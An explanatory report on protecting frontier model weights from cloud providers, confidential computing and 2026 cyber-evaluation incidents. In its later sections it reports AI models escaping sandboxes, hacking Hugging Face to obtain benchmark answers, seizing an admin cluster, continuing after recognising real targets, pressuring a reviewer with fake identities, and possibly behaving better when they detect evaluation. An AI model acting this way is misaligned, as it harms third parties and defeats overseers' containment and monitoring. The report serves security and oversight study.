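
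Anthropic's reason for the exclusion had changed, however. In May 2025 it said that the models' abilities did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it said that defending against such insiders and against states would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved", an admission that it couldn't provide that protection.

Anthropic listed ten notable controls:

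- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments
- approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to weights
- a block on unapproved software on employees' devices
- hardware keys for signing in
- a rule that only approved, Anthropic-managed devices can sign in to systems holding weights
- restrictions on where in the cloud anyone can store weights
- hourly sign-ins for privileged cloud accounts
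- separation between networks of different sensitivity
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive operations requested from unapproved network locations

Most of these controls would hinder a criminal who had stolen an Anthropic engineer's password, but they would do much less against a cloud provider. Several apply only to Anthropic's employees and their devices. The restrictions on cloud storage rely on policy tools that the provider runs. Limits on outgoing data could slow a remote theft by the provider's staff if Anthropic controls the limits, but they wouldn't stop a technician from carrying hardware out of the building. Cloud contracts divide responsibility for security between the provider and the customer, and these controls fall largely on the customer's side. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic planned another customer-side measure in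 October 2024, which was to audit its cloud environments regularly for settings that left them exposed.

Anthropic counts physical attacks and the compromise of cloud infrastructure among the six routes to theft it considers. It also lists Bedrock, Vertex and Azure as places where its main commercial models run. But it describes weight security for all of its environments together, so readers can't tell whether one host protects Claude better than another.

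Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. Sophisticated insiders and the most capable states were still out of scope. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to stop them. The Risk Report again listed ten controls, but this time six had caveats, which Anthropic redacted without saying which controls they applied to. Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions, since publishing a weakness could help a thief, but they prevent readers from judging how effective any single control is.

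Anthropic also warned in the August report that it expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security is unevenly developed. It also cited attackers improving faster than defences, and theft becoming more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways of getting at a model's abilities. The warning is consistent with Habryka's earlier argument that a developer's weights are only as secure as its compute providers. If five hosts each hold a complete copy, a thief has to breach only the least secure one. A developer that uses more providers to cut costs and avoid dependence may therefore be making its weights easier to steal.

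Keeping a model internal reduces the number of copies of it. In August Anthropic disclosed a model, known only as Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than anything it had released. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company had no plans to release it externally. Anthropic therefore doesn't need to put copies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's sales platforms, but it owns so few machines that it probably still runs the model on rented ones. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and criticised Anthropic for still giving its weights only ASL-3 protection.

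A supplier's workers can get past a developer's limits. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could only use the models, and nobody took any weights. Labelling companies have much less access than a cloud host, but in both cases Anthropic depends on people another company hires and supervises.

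After models accessed real computer systems during security tests that summer, Anthropic set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This shows that a developer can impose conditions on the companies that handle its models, but the requirements apply only to that kind of work, not to cloud hosting in general.

### Other developers, the EU code and California law

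METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that every developer it covered commits to protecting its models' weights from more sophisticated thieves as the models become more dangerous. This general commitment leaves open whether those thieves could include the developer's own cloud provider.

How much this matters depends on who owns the machines. When Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, the technicians are Google employees, so an ordinary insider-threat programme can include them. The same is true of models that Amazon and Microsoft train and run on their own clouds. OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's, because OpenAI depends on other companies' machines. A framework that clearly covered those hosts would have to classify their staff as insiders, outsiders or a separate group.

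The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It also frames security in terms of attackers. Developers of the most capable models that sign its safety chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. A cloud provider's technician could count as either, so a developer that took both seriously would have to consider its cloud provider. But the code lets the developer decide who counts as an insider and who counts as an outsider.

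California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording covers a cloud provider's technician however the developer defines "insider", so it avoids the problem that divided Habryka and Karnofsky. But the duty falls on the developer alone, and the developer must only describe its approach, not reach a set level of security. Anthropic says it deals with requirements like these in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a gap in the policy doesn't by itself put the company in breach of the law.

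### The White House accord and outside auditors

Outside auditors could check some of the claims that developers now ask the public to take on trust. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

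Google and SpaceX rent machines to Anthropic, so Google's and SpaceX's auditors could examine how the two companies protect a customer's weights, if the audits cover that business. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are among the main hosts for Anthropic and OpenAI but are not among the six. An auditor working for Anthropic or OpenAI could read the contracts with these hosts and the security certificates they supply, but would need the hosts' cooperation to inspect the machines or the access that the hosts' staff have. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could require developers to obtain that cooperation.

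## Can confidential computing keep the provider out?

Encrypting model weights in storage or in transit over a network doesn't protect them while the model runs. To answer a question, a chip multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the user's text, and it can't do that arithmetic on encrypted weights. Jang explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that training has the same problem, because the weights sit in working memory while the model learns.

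It is possible to compute on data without decrypting it, but the methods are still too slow for large AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The weights are readable while the model runs, but only inside a part of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot inspect.

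### From a locked file to a running model

Confidential computing runs programs in a sealed environment, called a trusted execution environment or an enclave. The hardware encrypts or isolates the environment's memory so that neither the operating system nor the provider's management layer can read it. The hardware also turns off the debugging tools that normally let an engineer watch a program run.

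Isolation isn't enough by itself, because the provider starts the environment and could load a program that copies the weights out. The developer therefore needs proof of what is running before it hands over the key. Suppose it wants to run its model on a provider's server that has an Intel processor and NVIDIA AI chips. Under the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the process would go roughly like this:

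1. The developer encrypts the weights on its own premises and uploads the encrypted file to the provider. It keeps the key in a key service on its own hardware.
2. The developer prepares a small program that can load a model and answer questions, and calculates the program's measurement. This is a short string of characters computed from the program's contents, and any change to the program changes the string.
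3. The provider starts the program in a sealed environment. The hardware takes its own measurement of what the provider actually started, including the low-level software underneath.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, using secret keys that Intel and NVIDIA vouch for. This step is attestation. The environment also creates a temporary pair of encryption keys and includes the public one in the statement.
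5. The developer's key service checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the environment's public key and sends it over.
6. Only that environment can decrypt the message. It recovers the key, decrypts the weights and starts answering questions.

If one of the provider's administrators changed the program to copy the weights out, the program's measurement would also change. The key service would then not send the key, and the administrator would have only an encrypted file.

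The developer no longer has to trust every administrator at the provider. But it now has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to have designed their chips properly and to keep their signing keys secret, because anyone who could forge a statement could obtain the weights. The provider also relies on the chip makers if it promises its own customers that nobody can read their questions. The chip makers depend on the provider to prevent tampering. NVIDIA fuses a signing key into each Blackwell chip during manufacture, but the chip is then used in a building that NVIDIA doesn't control.

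All of them also depend on whoever wrote the program. If the developer builds it alone, the provider and the users can't be sure that it doesn't record their questions, and if the provider builds it, the developer can't be sure that it doesn't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code, and then either rebuild the program to check that it matches the finished version or analyse the finished version itself.

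Security also depends on where the key is kept. The provider's key service is the most convenient option, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights. A service on the developer's machines avoids that risk but is harder to build well. For SL4 and SL5, the top two of RAND's five security levels, the hardware must generate and store the key inside the sealed environment.

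The example assumes that the provider and the maker of the protective hardware are different companies. With Amazon's Nitro System they are the same, so a developer has to accept Amazon's own signature as proof that Amazon's staff are shut out.

### Which chips and clouds offer it

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a confidential mode for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of AI chip, but not for the older A100. On machines with eight Hopper chips, NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between chips to improve performance, but on Blackwell machines it encrypts those links across up to eight chips.

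It is less clear whether confidential computing can keep the provider out of the chips that Amazon and Google design themselves, on which much of Claude runs. According to Rubinlake's *Confidential Computing for AI Tester*, Amazon relies on the Nitro System and related products, not on a sealed area inside its Trainium chips. Nitro Enclaves, the most tightly isolated of those products, could not use AI chips when researchers at Cambridge built a prototype on them in 2025. When Google tested one of its Gemini models in a sealed environment in 2026, it used an NVIDIA H100, a Hopper chip. This suggests but does not prove that Google's own chips were not ready for such use.

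Pattern Labs and Anthropic also considered AI chips with no confidential mode. The processor's sealed environment can be extended to cover such a chip, with hardware controls that stop anything else on the machine from reaching it. They concede that this protection is incomplete, because data travels unencrypted between the processor and the chip.

Anthropic's 2025 design principles cover inference, but not training or the security of links between AI chips. The ten controls that Anthropic listed in its February 2026 Risk Report did not include confidential computing, so it was probably not a main defence for Claude's weights at that point. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, estimates a chance of about 70 percent that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

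Apple built the best-known working system, *Private Cloud Compute*, to solve a different problem. It handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and Apple claims that nobody except the user can access the data, not even Apple. Apple promised to publish the software images for every version it runs and to list them in a log that nobody can edit without being detected. A user's device sends data only to machines that can prove they are running listed software, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2024).

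Outsiders can check far more of Apple's system than of an ordinary cloud service. But Apple makes the chips, writes the software and operates the machines. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, notes that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee to users. The system protects users' data from the company that owns the model, whereas a developer on a rented machine needs to protect the model from the company that owns the machine.

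The large cloud providers sell components that developers can use to build that protection. Google's Confidential Space runs programs in sealed environments and can release data only to approved programs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Confidential AI Inferencing runs a model inside a sealed virtual machine, with a public attestation policy that specifies the approved versions of the model and the software around it. Cohere, a Canadian developer, offers its models in a similar form. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that an Intel attestation service checks the environment before a customer sends any data.

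NVIDIA has also published a reference design that lets frontier developers run their newest models on machines their customers control. A bank could then use a model inside its own data centre without being able to copy it. Like a cloud provider today, the bank would physically control the machine and might have an interest in what is on it.

### How much slower is it?

Published measurements of confidential computing mostly cover a single machine with up to eight AI chips. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measure inference on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests inference and training on one server with B200 chips, changing only whether the protection is on. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing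 impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) makes similar comparisons on the Hopper H200 and the Blackwell B300. Rubinlake gives the results of NVIDIA's own B300 test from July 2026.

| Job | Chips | Measured slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | One H100 | Under 7% for most queries | Zhu and colleagues |
| Inference | One H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
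| Inference | One B200 | Under 1% with tuned software, 35–39% without | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | Eight B200s | About 3% for long answers, 14% for short ones | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | B300 system (up to eight chips) | 1–8% | NVIDIA, in Rubinlake |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13%, or 24% with a more compact number format | Asad and Grunseid |
| Fine-tuning | Eight H200s or B300s | 18–32% | Verma and Drean |

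The AI chip calculates at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from moving data and instructions across encrypted links. While a model writes an answer, the processor may send the chip hundreds of instructions for each token (a word or part of a word), and Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of instructions once and having the chip replay it. It can also move the slow copying of results to a separate worker, so that it doesn't hold up the next step.

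Without such changes, confidential computing can slow a model severely. When Verma and Drean used vLLM, a popular program for running models, without adapting it, the delay between tokens grew by about 30 percent on a busy machine and more than doubled on a lightly used one. With software that NVIDIA had adapted, the increase could be as low as 1 percent. Both teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, which gives them a reason to show that it can be fast, but they also published the unflattering results.

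Training is harder to speed up, because chips that share a model have to exchange results constantly. Asad and Grunseid traced the whole training slowdown to those encrypted exchanges and treated it as a limit of the hardware. Verma and Drean's higher figures come from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The highest, around 30 percent, came from a method that updates only a small part of the model. It does less arithmetic, so the delays take up a larger share of the running time. Even at 10 to 13 percent, a developer that rents $1 billion of computing power for training would lose roughly $100 million worth of it.

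None of these figures describes a frontier training run, which uses thousands of machines. Network cards can normally pass data straight to and from an AI chip's memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked that route on the system Asad and Grunseid used, so data would have to pass through each machine's processor. They didn't measure how much time this adds. A newer hardware standard could restore the direct route, but their system didn't support it yet. For now, there is good evidence that the slowdown from confidential computing is acceptable for inference, but little evidence that it is for frontier training.

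### What can still go wrong

The chip maker can make mistakes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes an error in AMD's protective firmware that could have let a server's administrator interfere with a sealed environment on some recent processors. AMD has released or scheduled fixes. The measurement can cover firmware too, so a developer can refuse to release its key to a machine with outdated firmware, but this protects only against errors that someone has already found.

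Attestation also doesn't show whether the approved program has faults. A faulty program still has the expected measurement, so it receives the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many ways this could happen, including bugs in third-party software and old versions that nobody removed from the approved list. Rubinlake adds that sensitive content can leak through logs and debugging files that leave the protected area.

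The provider can also still switch the machine off. Cohere's *Security Model* states that the infrastructure operator controls scheduling and can stop or restart the environment. A provider could use this power to disrupt a competitor's service, although doing so would not give it the model's weights. It can also cut off a dangerous customer without seeing what the customer is doing.

In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concluded that confidential computing is a useful addition to encryption in storage and in transit but is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system. The agency advised customers to adopt it only where the expected security benefits exceed the cost of development.

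### Physical attacks

In late 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat confidential-computing protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan mitigations because physical attacks were outside the scope of its product. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, and none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

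In December 2025, AMD released extra protections against a different physical attack, even though the attack fell outside the product's threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the protections as a precaution.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that sealed environments are supposed to protect against physical access. For many customers the chip makers' position is still reasonable. A hospital that worries about hackers and curious administrators gets real protection, because few of them can physically reach the server. But a developer that worries about its host can't rely on that, because the host owns or leases the building and employs the technicians.

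RAND's standard is also stricter than what the chip makers promise. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, a sealed environment for SL4 or SL5 must include protections against physical attacks. Hardware cannot meet that requirement by itself if its maker excludes such attacks from its security guarantees. Guards, cameras and rules requiring staff to work in pairs can provide some of this protection, but at a rented site the provider usually supplies those too.

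The industry has never promised complete protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, aims to make theft by a machine's operator no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". Whether a system achieves this depends on the value of what it holds. An attack that takes too much effort to be worthwhile for one company's customer records may be well worth it for a frontier model that cost billions of dollars to develop. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a rogue administrator working remotely, but much less well against Habryka's scenario of a theft ordered by the provider's leadership.

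### Sealing out the overseer as well

A provider that cannot read a customer's weights usually cannot read the customer's training data, code or queries either. If a developer seals its whole workload, the provider can't check whether the model is learning, for example, to design a pathogen. The provider can still see some information from outside, such as timing and the amount of data moving. But requiring providers to inspect the content of AI workloads would conflict with confidential computing, which is designed to prevent that access.

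Attestation may offer a way around this, because it can prove a narrow fact about a workload while keeping the rest secret. A developer and a provider could agree on a monitoring program that runs inside the sealed environment and reports only certain events. The provider would check the attested measurement to confirm that the developer hadn't altered or removed the monitor.

The Cambridge team mentioned earlier built a system that creates attested records of safety tests (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Attestable Audits*). The developer loads an encrypted model into a sealed environment, and an auditor loads encrypted test questions and the code that runs them. The environment runs the test, signs a statement linking the exact model and test to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log. When a user later sends the model a question, the answer comes with proof that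 the tested model produced it, so the developer couldn't pass the test with a safe model and then quietly serve a different one.

Their prototype worked, but the model was small and expensive to run. They tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Because Nitro Enclaves had no AI chips, the model ran on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the sealed environment and $0.12 on an AI chip. Using ordinary processors instead of an AI chip raised the cost about 22-fold, and the sealed environment roughly doubled it again. The 2026 measurements of NVIDIA's chips suggest that a new version would be far cheaper.

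An attested record also proves only that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test, and the test may have missed the danger. It doesn't cover machines that produce no records, so a developer could run an approved model in the sealed environment and a forbidden one elsewhere. To rule that out, an overseer would need to know about all the developer's machines.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

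Outside evaluators have had a similar problem for years. If they send their test questions to the developer, the developer could train future models on them and make later scores meaningless. If the developer hands over the model's weights instead, someone could steal them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that good outside testing has to protect both sides, and that existing methods protect evaluators particularly poorly. A sealed environment can run the model on the questions without showing the weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer.

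OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They ran the test on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. It was a rehearsal with nothing secret in it, so GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential questions.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the evaluation process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run and approving it. They wanted simpler signs that the system was secure, like the padlock in a web browser. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want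 to hide in a real test. Trask and colleagues warn that larger groups of chips might leak information through the timing of their communication.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind evaluations on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model. Evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the test questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each ran an evaluation.

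AVERI used questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI tests. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical paper on the pilot, describes the set-up as a single H100 in Google's Confidential Space. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them.

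The pilot shows that two organisations can test a real commercial model without exchanging their secrets, which the 2024 rehearsal could not show. It is weaker evidence that confidential computing can keep a provider out, because Google was both the developer and the host. AVERI's questions were on Google's machines in Google's building, and the hardware protecting them was not guaranteed to withstand physical attacks. That is acceptable in a friendly trial, but a regulator testing a reluctant developer would do better to use a host that neither side controls. The pilot's model also fitted on one chip, so the pilot did not test the method on the largest models, which need many.

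Some dangers are hard to find from a model's answers alone, such as when a model hides an ability during testing. Evaluators may then want to study the model's internal calculations, which developers are even more reluctant to allow. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, would let evaluators run approved kinds of analysis inside a sealed environment without seeing the raw weights. The environment would also limit how much information they could take out, so that nobody could rebuild the model from many innocent-looking results.

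To test whether such work is practical, Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips and recorded its internal activity with a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the protection slowed the work by 33 to 38 percent. Most of the slowdown came from the tool's design. To copy out the internal activity, the tool turned off the replay of recorded instructions that keeps confidential inference fast, so every instruction had to cross the encrypted link separately. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could keep the replay for layers that aren't being studied. Even without that improvement, an evaluator who needs a few hours of access can probably accept the slowdown.

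## Who watches a model that runs on someone else's infrastructure?

A sealed environment can keep a model's weights and an evaluator's questions secret during a test, but someone also has to make sure the model doesn't reach systems outside the test. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during security evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported an incident in its own testing.

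All of these evaluations measured hacking ability. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Testers turn off some of the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product to learn what the model could do without them. They rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the model's actions away from real systems.

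| Models involved | Whose test environment | What failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | The models escaped a sealed environment | The victim, Hugging Face, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July |
| Four Claude models | Irregular's | A mistake left internet access open | Anthropic searched its records in July and August |
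| OpenAI models | Irregular's | The same kind of mistake | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular's | The same kind of mistake | Meta disclosed it on 5 August |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's | AISI allowed internet access without setting clear limits on its use | AISI's security team noticed on 28 July |

In their published accounts, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI don't credit a cloud provider with noticing any of this.

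### A test environment left open by mistake

Irregular is a security-testing company whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The environment it supplied for these tests should have had no internet connection.

Anthropic discovered the open connection because of another company's incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the second day it had found three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. On 27 July it told Irregular and started contacting the three victims. It was able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed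 the break-in.

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, so the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and carried on even after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real. In another, Mythos 5 put harmful software online that then ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign about newer models, but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

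Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on 29 July, two days after it heard from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its model had broken into a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's. Meta disclosed an incident a day later. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", and Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

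One supplier's mistake had therefore exposed three competing developers, much as the failure of Microsoft's sign-in system in 2023 exposed many organisations at once. But the developers had chosen to test models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic had transcripts that would have revealed the problem if it had read them sooner. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment, its detection of unusual activity and how it authorises weaker safeguards for tests.

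Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that the company's first search missed. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, the independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case of similar or greater severity. The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but the January break-in still went unnoticed for about seven months.

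### An escape from a sealed environment

The Hugging Face incident involved no outside evaluator. OpenAI was testing models on a difficult hacking benchmark in its own environment, which had no direct internet access. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in software the environment depended on. They used it to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's answers.

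OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw unauthorised communication between agents and forbidden internet access as early as late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand their significance. Their teams closed off one route, rebuilt the affected service and allowed testing to resume, and within a week the models were inside Hugging Face's systems.

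Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its platform, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. By then the models had also taken administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster that supported its virtual machines. A cloud provider's management layer is so sensitive because it can give staff similar access, but in this case an AI model had obtained it.

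OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

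The test's design made the problem worse. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that couldn't solve a task the intended way rarely gave up. The missing safeguards mattered too. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the software and instructions that come with the public version of ChatGPT.

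OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward) where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's account.

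### Internet access given on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI connected the test environment to the internet so that the models could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

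In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and within about an hour the team had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also had not told the agents what they were allowed to do online.

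AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. A developer that depends on an evaluator to report problems may need a deadline for notification, especially if other testers are using the same model. OpenAI said it would set clearer rules for reporting and escalating incidents as part of a wider review of outside testing.

Anthropic and AISI later analysed the incident separately. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being evaluated. If the models behaved better because they recognised the evaluation, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how the same model would behave elsewhere, and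 monitoring in real use becomes more important.

### What Anthropic now asks of evaluators

On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to behave as intended. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed more of the problem to the models, saying that they explained away evidence that their targets were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

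Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had nothing else in place to stop the model when that failed. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and expanded its monitoring of internal agents, but this effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

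Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and resumed them after asking every organisation that tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the configuration before each evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision.
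- Confirm that each task has a solution, since agents often look for another way when it doesn't.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions the test allows, and phrase limits as instructions.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds.

The instruction about phrasing comes from the Irregular incidents. The statement "you have no internet access" can be false, and a model that accepts it may treat every system it reaches as simulated. "You should not access the internet" still applies even if someone has left a connection open.

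Checking the configuration would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's models, which escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. An evaluator needs a stronger sandbox and a monitor that can intervene to guard against that kind of escape. For tests that require internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes too far.

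The practices apply to partners that run cyber evaluations with their own software or environments, not to customers of models with normal safeguards. Anthropic says it also follows them internally and is preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. The published list includes no role for the cloud provider whose machines an evaluator might rent. A provider could see unexpected network traffic leaving a test, but it would need to know a test was under way and the traffic was forbidden.

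Anthropic also promised an independent review, and by 9 September it had signed an agreement giving METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI plans to have METR review AISI's incident too. In a separate METR publication from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it redacted nothing. METR expects different terms for future work.

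Outside evaluators also have to protect themselves. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May attackers probed its systems, apparently without reaching anything sensitive. METR's first scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Who screens for misuse on a provider's platform?

The developer chooses a small number of organisations for outside testing, while a model platform such as Amazon's Bedrock opens the model to very many customers. The developer still has reasons to look for misuse, but these are the cloud provider's customers, and the provider holds much of the information about them.

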